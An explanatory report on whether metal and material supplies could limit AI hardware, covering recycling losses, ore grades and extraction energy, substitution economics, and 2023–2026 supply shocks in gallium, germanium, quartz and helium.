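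Accelerators may wear out sooner than other equipment because they run hot for months at a time. Falk and colleagues consider one to three years a realistic lifespan under heavy use. One of their sources followed 18,688 Nvidia cards for nearly seven years and found that failures needing intervention, such as replacement, clustered around 2.8 years. Anecdotal reports suggest five to seven years, so the true figure is uncertain. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, modelled the footprint of AI video generation and found that uncertainty about the lifespan of accelerators affected their estimate of metal depletion 4.4 times as much as uncertainty about the number of videos did.

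Before a storage drive changes hands, its owner has to destroy the data. The surest method is to shred the drive into pieces a centimetre or two across. Flash drives need smaller pieces because a single memory chip could otherwise survive intact. Shredding is fast and cheap, but it makes the drive unusable, and WeLOOP cites studies in which it reduced the recovery of rare earths to below 10%. Overwriting the data keeps the drive usable and raises its scrap value from €0.25–0.50 per kilogram to €0.75–1.00. Many owners still choose shredding; a drive weighs less than a kilogram, so the extra scrap value is well under a euro, while European data-protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's turnover for a data breach.

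The largest loss in recycling consumer electronics happens at collection, because people leave old phones in drawers or throw them out with household rubbish. Collection should be much easier at data centres, which keep thousands of similar machines at a known address. This is only a reasonable guess, since WeLOOP found no specific information about how data-centre equipment is recycled.

At the recycling plant, workers remove the batteries, cables and circuit boards, and often the processors. European law requires recyclers to remove the boards. Removing them by hand takes one to three minutes per server or switch, and it pays because the boards contain most of the precious metals. Workers don't spend a minute looking for a component worth a few cents, so small parts stay attached to other parts, which accounts for some of the loss at this stage.

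Everything else goes through a shredder. Magnets pull out the steel. A changing magnetic field then induces electric currents in the aluminium and copper pieces, and the resulting force pushes them off the conveyor belt, away from the plastic. This works well on pieces of a single material, but many fragments contain several metals. A copper wire wrapped around a steel bracket ends up with the steel, and so do crumbs of neodymium magnet, which cling to it.

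Metal sorted into the wrong recycling stream often ends up in an alloy where it isn't wanted. Copper that enters a steel furnace dissolves in the steel and makes it prone to cracking during hot rolling. Steelmakers remove many impurities by blowing oxygen through the melt, but that would burn the iron before the copper, so they dilute the copper with cleaner iron instead. This leaves the copper in the steel, where nobody can use it as copper. Magnesium from servers mostly stays in recycled aluminium, which is less of a waste because many aluminium alloys need some magnesium.

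### Why smelters recover gold but lose tantalum

Only nine large companies worldwide recycle circuit boards at scale, using processes that the copper and lead industries developed. WeLOOP describes the process at Umicore, a Belgian company, as recovering the most elements with the smallest reported losses.

Umicore feeds boards, processors and connectors into a furnace at about 1,200 °C, along with old catalysts and by-products from other metal plants. The plastic burns and supplies some of the heat. The rest melts and separates into copper and a lead-rich slag of molten oxides. Umicore dissolves the copper and recovers it with an electric current, leaving the gold, silver, platinum and palladium in the residue. The slag goes to a lead furnace, which yields the lead and more precious metals. A nickel-rich by-product goes to its own refining line, and a separate plant recovers indium, selenium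 and tellurium.

Rare earths, silicon and tantalum nevertheless end up in the slag because they hold oxygen tightly. The operators keep just enough oxygen in the furnace for iron to form an oxide while copper stays metallic, and any element that holds oxygen more tightly than iron does joins the iron in the slag. The table shows the minimum energy needed to free one mole of oxygen gas from each oxide at 25 °C, taken from standard chemical tables. The values are lower at furnace temperatures, but the order is the same.

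| Metal | Oxide | Energy to free a mole of oxygen | Where the metal goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | none that is stable | – | copper |
| Copper | Cu₂O | 290 kJ | copper |
| Iron | FeO | 500 kJ | slag |
| Gallium | Ga₂O₃ | 670 kJ | mostly slag |
| Tantalum | Ta₂O₅ | 760 kJ | slag |
| Neodymium | Nd₂O₃ | 1,150 kJ | slag |

Gold is also easier to recover because it dissolves readily in molten copper, which collects it from many tonnes of scrap. The refinery then has to extract the gold from only a small residue.

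A smelter could in principle remove oxygen from the melt until even tantalum oxide broke down, but all the iron oxide would turn to metal first, leaving a large amount of impure iron with a trace of tantalum in it. Neodymium binds oxygen so strongly that this would not work in any ordinary furnace.

Treating the cold slag with chemicals to recover tantalum is possible but rarely worthwhile. A standard server weighs 15.8 kilograms and contains 0.3 grams of tantalum, or 19 parts per million. The minimum work needed to separate the tantalum at that concentration is negligible, but a plant starting from whole servers would have to process more than 50 kilograms of them for each gram. Gold is only four times as concentrated in the same server, but it is worth recovering because a gram sells for hundreds of times as much as a gram of tantalum and the copper process collects it almost for free.

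Recyclers can best recover tantalum and the rare earths before they reach the furnace, while they are still concentrated. Most of the tantalum in a server is in capacitors (small components that store charge), which a worker or a robot could pick off the board. The magnets in a hard disk are about a third rare earths. Hydrogen makes a magnet swell and crumble into a powder that manufacturers can press into new magnets. In 2020 this method was at the pilot stage, and WeLOOP judged that recovering rare earths from magnets was not yet profitable, partly because the magnets' protective plating has to come off first.

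Since then, the disk maker Western Digital and two recycling companies have experimented with extracting rare earths and other metals from old servers from Microsoft's American data centres, according to WindowsMode's *Turning Obsolescence into Opportunity*. In a company statement quoted by GIXtools, the group said its acid-free process recovered about 90% of the "elemental and rare earth materials". That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the phrase also covers steel and aluminium, which make up far more of the weight than rare earths and are much easier to recover.

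Gallium has the poorest prospects for recovery. It sits in very thin layers on a few small chips, so recyclers can't remove it in one piece as they can a magnet. Manufacturers do recycle gallium from their own production waste, where it is much more concentrated.

### Measured recovery rates

There seem to be no published recovery rates for AI hardware, so the evidence has to come from statistics on electronic waste in general. The UN-backed Global E-waste Monitor (2024), which covers everything with a plug or a battery, reports that the world generated a record 62 million tonnes of e-waste in 2022, up from 34 million in 2010. Of the 2022 total, 22.3% was documented as formally collected and recycled. Its press release valued the recoverable resources left unaccounted for at $62 billion, and projected 82 million tonnes of waste and a recycling rate of only 20% in 2030.

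The 22.3% figure is a poor estimate of how much of any particular metal is recovered. It is probably too low for copper, because informal recyclers recover copper too, often by burning the insulation off cables. It is far too high for rare earths, because a licensed recycler can follow the rules and still lose a machine's neodymium in the slag. Recycled e-waste meets 1% of the demand for rare earths, according to EUWID's *Global e-waste arisings growing more quickly than recycling capacity*, a trade-press article about the same study.

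Manufacturers' figures can mislead in a similar way. Fujitsu calculated that 39,887 of the 41,001 grams in one of its rack servers are recyclable, or 97%. But gold, tantalum, tungsten and rare earths together make up only about 0.1% of the weight of the standard server described earlier, so a recycler could lose all of these metals and still recover 97% of a server's weight. Fujitsu's figure also counts all material that could be recycled, whether or not anyone recycles it.

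Figures for individual metals are more useful. WeLOOP compiled end-of-life recycling rates of 68% for cobalt, 39% for magnesium, 1–10% for antimony, less than 1% for rare earths and zero for beryllium. It gives an overall rate of about 1% for "critical raw materials" in electronic waste, which are those the European Union considers both important and at risk of shortage. Its figure of 10–25% for tantalum seems inconsistent with its remark that nobody currently recovers tantalum from discarded products. The figure most likely reflects other uses of tantalum, such as alloys, or includes factory scrap.

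The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) found the same pattern much earlier. For *Recycling Rates of Metals* (2011), an expert panel reviewed published estimates for 60 metals. Eighteen had end-of-life recycling rates above 50%, and 34 had rates below 1%, with few in between. A second UNEP report, *Metal Recycling* (2013), explained much of this with a "metal wheel", a diagram of which elements each type of smelter recovers and which it loses. WeLOOP applies the wheel to circuit boards and finds that copper smelting recovers the most, lead smelting complements it, and an iron furnace recovers none of the scarce metals.

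Recycling rates describe one pass through the system. *Losses and lifetimes of metals in the economy* (Charpentier Poncelet et al., 2022) modelled one year's extraction of 61 metals through manufacturing, use and repeated recycling until it was lost. Iron and its main alloying metals stayed in the economy for an average of 150 years, and precious metals for 61 years. Specialty metals, a group that includes many of the minor metals in electronics, lasted 12 years, not much longer than the life of a single product. For 43 of the 61 metals, the largest losses came during waste management and recycling.

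AI has added little to the world's electronic waste so far. *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (Wang et al., 2024) estimated that AI would produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes from 2020 to 2030, depending on how fast it grew. Even the upper figure is less than 1% of all the electronic waste expected in those years. The paper also found that measures such as using servers longer and reusing their parts could reduce AI's waste by 16–86%. That wide range suggests that the reduction depends more on what owners do with old servers than on the servers themselves.

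### How many lifetimes a metal gets

Suppose recyclers return a share r of some metal to use at the end of each product's life. The original batch serves for one full lifetime, a share r of it serves for a second, r² for a third, and so on. The total number of lifetimes is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

The recovery rate r is the product of the success rates at each step. If people collect 95% of the discarded products, sort 95% of the metal in them correctly and recover 95% of that in the smelter, r is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A batch of metal then lasts for seven product lifetimes in all. If r is 0.2, which is close to the documented rate for electronic waste, the metal lasts for 1.25.

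The same quantity determines how much fresh metal it takes to keep a fixed number of machines running. If the machines contain a stock S of the metal and last L years, owners retire S/L of it each year. Recyclers return a share r of this, so mines or stockpiles have to supply

(1 − r)S/L

For example, the highest scenario in Coignion and colleagues has 14.9 million accelerators generating video in 2030. If each contained as much copper as an A100, the total would be about 20,500 tonnes. With a lifespan of three years, keeping that many accelerators running would take:

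| Recovery rate | Total lifetimes | Fresh copper per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 6,800 tonnes |
| 20% | 1.25 | 5,500 tonnes |
| 50% | 2 | 3,400 tonnes |
| 86% | 7 | 1,000 tonnes |
| 95% | 20 | 340 tonnes |

The rates at each step multiply to give r, so r is limited most by the lowest rate. If people collect only 20% of the machines, increasing the later recovery from 95% to 99% raises r only from 0.19 to 0.198. Increasing collection to 50% raises r to about 0.48. Using machines longer can save as much copper as recycling them better. Making accelerators last six years instead of three halves the need for new copper, as would raising r from 0.2 to 0.6.

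Both formulas assume that the number of machines stays constant, but growth increases the need for fresh metal. Falk and colleagues cite a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that data-centre capacity suitable for AI will grow by 33% a year until 2030. If purchases of accelerators grew at that rate and each lasted three years, the number retired in a given year would be only 43% of the number bought. Recycling could then supply at most 43% of the metal for new accelerators, and less than a tenth if recyclers recovered only 20% of the metal in old ones. Cobalt probably shows the same effect. In WeLOOP's figures, its end-of-life recycling rate is 68%, but recycled cobalt makes up only 35% of supply.

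The formulas also count unrecovered metal as permanently lost. This assumption is too pessimistic over the long periods that Ayres considered, but more realistic over the few decades that matter for most AI forecasts.

Poor recycling is not an immediate threat. If ten million servers each contain 0.3 grams of tantalum and last three years, and recyclers recover none of it, replacing the servers takes one tonne of tantalum a year. Mines produce roughly 2,000 tonnes a year. But if mining stopped, a metal with a recovery rate near zero would last for one generation of hardware, or perhaps two if owners kept their old machines running longer.

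### Which losses people could avoid

The losses from shredding drives for security result from policy. If regulators and customers accepted overwriting as proof that the data is gone, owners could resell many of the drives, and recyclers could remove the magnets from the rest. The risk of a leak might be too high for the most sensitive data, but it is hard to believe that every shredded drive needed to be shredded.

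Design choices cause other losses. Manufacturers add antimony to the plastic of circuit boards as a flame retardant and beryllium to the copper of connectors, and both are then very hard to extract. They also plate magnets against corrosion and build servers whose parts work only with their own firmware. Manufacturers could change these designs if a metal became scarce enough, though doing so could make the hardware worse or more expensive.

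Methods for recovering rare earths and tantalum exist at least in pilot plants, but companies don't build full-size ones, mostly because new metal is cheap and its price is volatile. This can change fairly quickly. WindowsMode cites a 2026 Reuters report that Korea Zinc, one of the world's largest smelting companies, was in talks with American technology firms about extracting rare earths from data-centre waste. The report came about a year after China restricted exports of seven rare earths.

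A copper smelter can't produce metallic neodymium, because neodymium holds oxygen more tightly than copper does, and no price or law can change that. But this loss is avoidable, because the neodymium can be kept out of the smelter. The unavoidable losses are smaller. Droplets of copper get trapped in slag, cutting and shredding produce dust, and the last few per cent of any metal cost the most to recover. These losses keep r below 1, but they don't explain a recovery rate of 1%.

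The lead-acid batteries that many data centres use for backup power show how much avoidable losses matter. Lead is cheap, but each battery contains several kilograms of it in a case that is easy to break open, and European law requires recyclers to recover at least 65% of the battery's weight. According to 2016 figures quoted by WeLOOP, recyclers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom recovered 78% to 90%. Data centres are now replacing these batteries with lithium-ion ones, which last longer and store more energy for their weight but are more complicated to recycle.

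## Mining poorer ores and finding substitutes

Recycling loses some of every metal, so miners have to replace the losses even if the number of machines stays the same. Known deposits of gallium and helium would last for centuries at present rates, and so would copper if we include deposits that geologists expect to exist but haven't found. The shortages of 2023–2026 came from export controls and a war rather than from exhausted deposits. In the long run, the problem is cost, because extracting copper or gold from ordinary rock would take hundreds of times as much energy as extracting it from today's ores. People would therefore have to use less of these metals or replace them with more common ones.

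### Reserves, resources and ordinary rock

People who predict that a mineral will run out often confuse reserves, resources and crustal abundance. The US Geological Survey (USGS) defines reserves as the part of known deposits that companies could extract profitably at the time of the estimate. Resources include reserves, known deposits that might become profitable, and deposits that geologists expect to exist but nobody has found. Crustal abundance is an element's average concentration in the Earth's crust, whether or not it would be profitable to mine.

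For copper, these quantities differ enormously. The first three rows of the table use figures from *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a chapter of the USGS's annual survey of minerals. The fourth figure comes from an industry fact sheet, *Long Term Availability of Copper*. The fifth is calculated from the fact sheet's average concentration of copper in the crust, 67 parts per million.

| Copper | Amount (billion tonnes) | Years at 2025 mine output |
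|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 0.98 | 43 |
| Identified resources | 1.5 | 65 |
| Identified and undiscovered resources | 5 | 217 |
| All deposits within 3.3 km of the surface | 300 | 13,000 |
| All continental rock to the same depth | about 90,000 | about 4 million |

Copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. According to the USGS, miners have since produced 712 million tonnes, two and a half times that amount, and reserves have more than tripled. People who expect copper to run out usually cite the first row, but they could have made the same forecast in 1970.

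This happens because reserves are more like a company's working inventory than a measurement of all the ore in the Earth. Drilling is expensive, so a company with decades of ore has little reason to pay to prove more. The International Copper Study Group's page *Long Term Availability of Copper* reports that, since 1960, reserves have averaged enough for 38 years of use. Forecasters have repeatedly treated this inventory as all there was. Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, quotes the geologist Ira Joralemon, who predicted in 1924 that the world's copper would last "hardly a score of years".

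These failures show that reserves can't be used to predict when a resource will run out, but they don't show that deposits are unlimited. Companies would keep about 40 years of reserves whether many or few undiscovered deposits remained, at least until exploration began to fail.

Years of resources can overstate how long copper will last, because they assume constant use. If copper mining grew by 2% a year, 217 years of resources would last about 85 years, and the 13,000 years in the fourth row would shrink to about 280. The fourth row is also the least certain, because it comes from a model of how deposits form and move through the crust, and nobody has found most of those deposits. But even 85 years is much longer than most forecasts of how long it will take before AI can do all of a researcher's job. The table therefore suggests that resources would last long enough to build a given level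 of AI for the first time, but it gives much less reason to think that AI could keep expanding indefinitely.

### Why poorer ore takes more energy

A typical copper mine blasts and hauls rock, crushes it and grinds it to powder. It then stirs the powder into water, where the copper minerals stick to rising bubbles and float off. Only this concentrate goes to the smelter. The energy for all the earlier steps depends on how much rock the mine handles, so the total per kilogram of copper is roughly

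E = a/(g × r) + b

where a is the energy to mine and grind a tonne of ore, g is the kilograms of copper in that tonne, r is the share the mine recovers, and b is the energy to smelt and refine a kilogram. Some plausible round numbers are a = 40 kilowatt-hours (kWh), r = 0.9 and b = 4 kWh:

| Copper in the ore | Ore per kg of copper | Energy per kg of copper |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 kg | 5 kWh |
| 1% | 110 kg | 8 kWh |
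| 0.5% | 220 kg | 13 kWh |
| 0.1% | 1,100 kg | 48 kWh |

At high ore grades, smelting uses most of the energy, so a fall in grade makes little difference. At grades well below 1%, the energy needed nearly doubles each time the grade halves.

Miners have already coped with a large fall in ore grade. Roots of Progress reports that the copper content of ore fell from 12% or more in the eighteenth century to less than 1% by the end of the twentieth. Producing a unit of copper now takes 16 times as much stone as in 1900, but the price has stayed mostly flat because extraction has become about 16 times as efficient. This is probably the optimists' best evidence. However, energy use may have risen even though the price didn't, because some of the saving came from huge shovels and trucks that replaced labour by burning cheap fuel. Another sixteenfold improvement is possible in principle, since grinding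 mills turn most of their energy into heat rather than into smaller grains, but it isn't guaranteed.

The Sherwood plot, named after the chemical engineer Thomas Sherwood, shows a similar pattern across different materials. It plots each material's price against its concentration in the source, on logarithmic scales. The points lie near a straight line on which a material ten times as dilute costs about ten times as much, so a tonne of ore is worth roughly the same whatever the metal. A tonne of 0.6% copper ore contains 6 kilograms of copper, worth about $58 at Flanagan's average London price for 2025. A tonne of typical gold ore contains about a gram of gold, worth about $110 in the same year. The gold ore was therefore worth only about twice as much as the copper ore, although gold cost more than 11,000 times as much as copper per gram.

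The line is a reasonable guide to the price of poorer ore, but it includes only materials that somebody buys. Nobody mines a metal that would cost more than it is worth to anyone, so such metals never appear on the plot.

The geologist Brian Skinner argued in the 1970s that the cost of extracting metal from poorer ores would jump at some point. In ore, copper forms its own minerals, which grinding can free from the surrounding rock. In ordinary rock, most copper atoms are scattered singly inside the crystals of other minerals, replacing atoms such as iron. Grinding can't free these atoms, however fine the powder, so miners would have to break down the crystals themselves by melting or dissolving the rock. Skinner called this threshold the mineralogical barrier and put it at a grade of about 0.1% for copper.

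Melting a tonne of rock takes about 500 kWh, over ten times as much energy as mining and grinding it. At 67 parts per million, a tonne contains 67 grams of copper, so each kilogram would take about 7,500 kWh, nearly 600 times as much as from 0.5% ore. By this rough calculation, getting the 23 million tonnes that mines now produce each year from such rock would take about 170,000 terawatt-hours (TWh), roughly as much energy as people use in a year.

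Supplying copper for AI hardware alone would be much more manageable. The 1,400 tonnes of copper in a million A100 cards would take about 10 TWh to extract this way. Each card draws up to 400 watts, so this is about as much energy as the million cards would use in three years of continuous running. That is a lot of energy, but not a prohibitive amount. Nearly all the copper is in the heatsink, so manufacturers could avoid most of this energy use by switching to aluminium, which conducts heat about 60% as well. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the crust and forms major minerals in ordinary rock, so Skinner's barrier does not apply to it, or to iron or silicon.

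Geologists do not know how suddenly costs would rise at the barrier. Skinner suspected there was little copper at grades between today's ores and ordinary rock, in which case costs would jump when the ores ran out. If intermediate grades are common, costs will rise gradually and people will have decades to adjust. Few people have looked for these grades, because mining companies have no reason to survey rock they can't sell.

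### Gold from common rock

David Denkenberger is generally optimistic that companies will scale up solutions in time, but he found that meeting current demand for gold and silver from common rock might take more than the entire world economy. Computers use gold because it resists corrosion, and he thought it might be hard to replace there. He expected this to slow the economy but not to threaten civilization.

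Common estimates put gold at up to 4 parts per billion of the Earth's crust, or 4 milligrams per tonne. At the upper figure, one gram of gold requires 250 tonnes of rock. Grinding takes 10–20 kWh per tonne, so grinding alone would use 2,500–5,000 kWh per gram of gold. That is 33 to 67 million times the minimum work needed to separate gold at this concentration, which is about 270 joules per gram.

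Most of the simplifications in this estimate make it too low. Some geochemists put the crustal average for gold nearer 1.5 parts per billion, which would multiply the rock and energy needed by 2.7. The grinding figure is about right for hard rock ground to a tenth of a millimetre, but finer grains of gold would need finer grinding. The estimate also assumes that the plant recovers all the gold, and it leaves out quarrying, hauling and chemicals. Gold mines commonly use a few hundred grams of sodium cyanide per tonne of ore. At that rate, each gram of gold would require roughly 100 kilograms.

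How serious this is depends on the demand for gold. The world buys about 5,000 tonnes of gold a year, including about 270 tonnes for electronics. It generates about 31,000 TWh of electricity a year.

| Gold from common rock | Rock to grind | Electricity for grinding | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demand (5,000 t a year) | 1,250 billion t | 12,500–25,000 TWh | 40–80% |
| Electronics (270 t a year) | 68 billion t | 680–1,350 TWh | 2–4% |
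| One million A100 cards (40 kg) | 10 million t | 0.1–0.2 TWh | less than 0.001% |

Denkenberger's claim looks plausible. If a tonne of rock had to yield $110 of gold, as on the Sherwood plot, a gram would cost $27,500 and a year's demand would cost nearly $140 trillion, more than the world's annual economic output. The true figure might be less than half that, since gold now sells for far more than it costs to mine.

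Electricity would be a small part of the cost of extracting gold from common rock. At 10 cents per kWh, grinding would add only $250–500 per gram. The rest would pay for trucks, mills, chemicals and workers, so the gold would be expensive even if energy were very cheap. This weakens the argument's second premise, that people can recover scattered matter given enough energy. Supplying even the electronics industry's share of gold this way would require about two-thirds as much rock as all the material that people now extract each year.

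Grinding enough rock to get the gold in an A100 would take 100–200 kWh, which the card uses in about 10 to 21 days at full power. But nobody would need to do this for AI, because there are about 220,000 tonnes of gold above ground, mostly in jewellery and bars. Electronics would take about 800 years to use that up at the present rate, even without recycling. Gold is one of the few scarce metals that already has the large stockpile that Ayres's recycling economy requires. If mines closed, the price would rise until owners sold, and chipmakers could outbid jewellers because a card worth thousands of dollars contains only about $4 of gold.

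### Substitution

The physicists Harold Goeller and Alvin Weinberg made the classic case for substitutes in *The Age of Substitutability* (1976), which examined what could replace each element that industry uses if its ores ran out. They concluded that society could live on nearly inexhaustible materials, such as iron, aluminium, magnesium, glass, cement and plastics, with little loss in living standards. Their main exceptions were phosphorus, some trace elements that crops need, and the hydrocarbons in fossil fuels. They also assumed an inexhaustible source of energy, so their case depends on the argument's third premise.

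They were thinking mainly of bulk uses such as pipes, wires and car bodies, where many materials work well enough. A laser or a transistor depends on the exact electronic structure of its material, so fewer substitutes exist and a poor one may not work at all. But these devices need so little material that people can afford to pay a lot for it.

Economists considered the same question more abstractly. Couix (2019), in *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production*, traces the dispute between Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz, who started from standard models of economic growth, and Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen. Solow represented the economy's output Q as

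Q = K^α × R^β × L^γ

where K is capital (machines and buildings), R is the flow of a non-renewable resource, L is labour, and the exponents add up to 1. Output is zero without the resource, but enough capital can make up for any reduction short of zero. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.05. Halving the flow of the resource then lowers output by about 3%, and 12% more capital restores it. Ten times as much capital would make up for cutting the resource to a millionth.

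Solow proved that an economy like this, with a constant population and no technical progress, can keep consumption constant forever on a finite stock if α is greater than β. The economy uses less of the resource each year, so total use never exceeds the stock, and it accumulates capital to compensate. Stiglitz allowed the population to grow at rate n and technology to improve output at rate λ. Consumption per head can then stay constant if n is less than λ/β. If β is 0.05 and the population grows by 1% a year, technical progress of just over 0.05% a year is enough.

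These results depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the resource becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, producers raise the ratio of capital to resource by σ per cent. Solow's formula has σ equal to 1. In the more general family of formulas where σ is constant but can take other values, and without technical progress, there are three cases:

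| Elasticity of substitution | Output with none of the resource | Output per unit of resource | Constant consumption forever from a finite stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | possible | unlimited | possible |
| Exactly 1 | zero | unlimited | possible if α > β |
| Below 1 | zero | limited | impossible |

A resource is therefore essential, in the sense that output is zero without it, when σ is 1 or less. It also sets a ceiling on output when σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5, for example, the formula becomes

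Q = 1/(α/K + β/R + γ/L)

and however much capital and labour the economy has, output stays below R/β.

The dispute is thus largely about the value of σ when a resource is very scarce. Solow and Stiglitz cited estimates above 1. Stiglitz admitted that a pessimist could expect σ to fall as scarcity grows, and Couix adds that data from times of plenty can't settle this. He also points out that Solow and Stiglitz's concrete examples of substitution, such as replacing oil with solar energy, did not match the model, which has no alternative to its single resource.

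Georgescu-Roegen first objected that building more capital uses up resources too. That is true but doesn't refute Solow, whose model already takes the resources for new capital out of total output. His better objection was that machines transform materials and can't substitute for them. If a factory wastes 20% of its copper when making wire, a perfect machine would save that 20%, but no machine could make the same wire with less copper than the wire contains.

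Couix replies that this limit holds only for an unchanged product. A telephone company can provide the same service without copper wire, and Flanagan notes that optical fibre has replaced copper in telecommunications. Georgescu-Roegen answered that even redesign must reach a limit, since any service takes some matter and energy. Couix concludes that neither side proved its claim, which seems fair. But Georgescu-Roegen's last point is hard to deny for computing, because every computer must be made of matter. Neither the growth model nor thermodynamics shows how far away the limit is.

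For metals, even the pessimists' case is less severe than the table suggests. The resource in Solow's model is used up, as oil is, whereas metal remains available for recycling. If σ is below 1 but recycling and poor ores supply a steady flow, output has a ceiling but need not decline, so scarcity would limit AI without ending it.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Julian Simon's bet with Paul Ehrlich is often treated as a test of these theories. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) reports that Ehrlich and his colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 of each on 29 September 1980. If the metals cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but tin fell from $8.72 to $3.88 a pound and tungsten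 fell by more than half. Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07, because the five metals together had lost about 58% of their real price.

Simon was right about the decade, but he was lucky in when the bet ran. Litowitz and colleagues cite the investor Jeremy Grantham, who found that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until 2011. This agrees with the broader analysis, in which Ehrlich would have won around 60% of possible bets.

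Neither result is much evidence about depletion. The price of tin, for instance, fell partly because an international cartel that had held it up collapsed in 1985, and metal prices rose in the 2000s largely because China was industrializing quickly. Price changes over a decade mostly reflect changes in mining, manufacturing and politics, which hide the slow effect of falling ore grades.

Comparing prices across places can help distinguish depletion from trade barriers. Depletion raises the cost of producing a metal, so it should raise the price everywhere and for a long time, while a trade barrier raises the price on one side of the barrier. In 2025 copper averaged a record $4.80 a pound on the New York exchange, 9% more than the $4.40 it averaged in London. The gap had been 7 cents the year before. Flanagan reports that analysts blamed uncertainty over American tariffs. US imports of refined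 copper nearly doubled as buyers rushed to import it before any tariffs took effect, and stocks in the country more than tripled. Lower ore grades did reduce output at several American mines that year, but depletion doesn't explain the price gap between New York and London.

### Gallium and germanium

Some metals are produced mainly as by-products of other materials, so their supply depends on the markets for those materials. Gallium comes mostly from plants that process bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and germanium comes mainly from zinc ores and some types of coal. A Tennessee mine that produced zinc ore containing germanium suspended operations in November 2023. According to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), it stayed shut while the average price of germanium metal rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025. Germanium is too small a part of the mine's income to keep it open.

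Gallium is not close to running out. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, estimates that the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of it, enough for over a thousand years at the 2025 production rate of 900 tonnes a year. Bauxite contains an average of 50 parts per million of gallium, and miners extract about 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year. That ore contains about 22,000 tonnes of gallium, of which producers recover only 4%.

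China produced 99% of primary gallium in 2025. It introduced export controls in August 2023, banned exports to the United States in December 2024, and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports a further suspension from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, covering gallium, germanium and antimony. A ban on sales for military use remains in force.

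American buyers got through the ban fairly well. Their imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25 tonnes, and the average price rose by only about 30%. Canada and Japan had been larger suppliers than China even before the ban. Mostly idle factories in other countries could produce an estimated 100 tonnes a year, five times American consumption. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production between 2013 and 2016, although no deposit had run out.

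Germanium buyers had a harder time. China exported 36.7 tonnes of the metal in the first nine months of 2023 but only 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025, and the European price rose from $3,150 to $5,380 a kilogram between January and October 2025. "China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication," in *Tom's Hardware*, describes a similar slowdown in shipments of germanium and quartz to Taiwan. Tolcin found too little data on germanium reserves to say how long they would last, so depletion is harder to rule out than for gallium. But depletion can't plausibly explain why exports fell by four-fifths in two years, a decline that began with an export-licensing scheme.

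Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, generalizes this pattern by measuring how concentrated the supply of each input to AI is. The measure is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share, so a single supplier scores 10,000. Gallium production scores close to 9,800. For every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves were less concentrated than the refining, which suggests that the concentration comes from where people built refineries rather than from geology. Governments and companies can build refineries elsewhere, though slowly.

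Schnebele also argues that the danger is losing an input altogether rather than paying more for it. A gram of gallium costs about 58 cents, so even a hundredfold rise would hardly affect the price of a server that contains a fraction of a gram. But a server whose optical links need gallium lasers can't communicate properly without them. He lists some alternatives, including indium phosphide for lasers at certain wavelengths, but indium is itself a by-product, mostly of zinc production.

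### High-purity quartz

Silicon makes up 27% of the Earth's crust, but making wafers also requires extremely pure quartz. Manufacturers melt the silicon in quartz crucibles before pulling it into crystals, and impurities in the crucible would contaminate the melt. Most of the best quartz comes from around the town of Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Roots of Progress recommends scepticism about warnings of dependence on particular resources, including this quartz, because a resource is just one solution to a problem and people can usually find another.

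That confidence is mostly justified for quartz. Hurricane Helene shut the Spruce Pine mines in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks, without any widespread halt in chipmaking. Manufacturers can also make very pure silica from chemicals, at a higher cost. A longer closure would have been more serious, because stocks of quartz and crucibles would have run down before anyone could build enough factories for synthetic silica. The risk is therefore an interruption in supply rather than depletion.

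### Helium

Toby Ord's possible exception was a material that is rare, essential, irreplaceable and difficult to recycle. Of the materials used to make chips, helium comes closest to this description. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), the physicist Moses Chan says that neon could also cool chips during manufacture but might cost 10,000 times as much. Released helium mixes into the air and eventually escapes to space, so using it depletes the supply.

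Helium had the largest supply shock of 2026. Qatar produced a third of the world's helium in 2025, according to Goodin (2026) in *Helium and Rare Gases*. During its war with Israel and the United States, Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, cutting off about 30% of world supply. St. John (2026) reports in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* that Iranian strikes also damaged Qatari infrastructure and that Russia restricted its helium exports in April. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July, according to Hsiao (2026) in *China's temporary helium export ban*.

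Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, was vulnerable because it bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July the United States had become the leading supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The gas company Nippon Sanso raised its helium prices in Japan by more than 30% (Chiang, 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*). In November a chemist interviewed by Marketplace had not heard of any chip plant closing, though one American chipmaker said that a supplier had restricted its deliveries.

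Chipmakers are better off than a 30% loss of helium suggests because other users can give it up more easily. Lifting gas, welding and diving account for 30% of US helium use, and Goodin lists substitute gases for at least some applications of all three. Redirecting helium to chip plants still takes time because buyers have long contracts and liquid helium slowly boils away in transit. The US government had also sold its strategic helium reserve in 2024.

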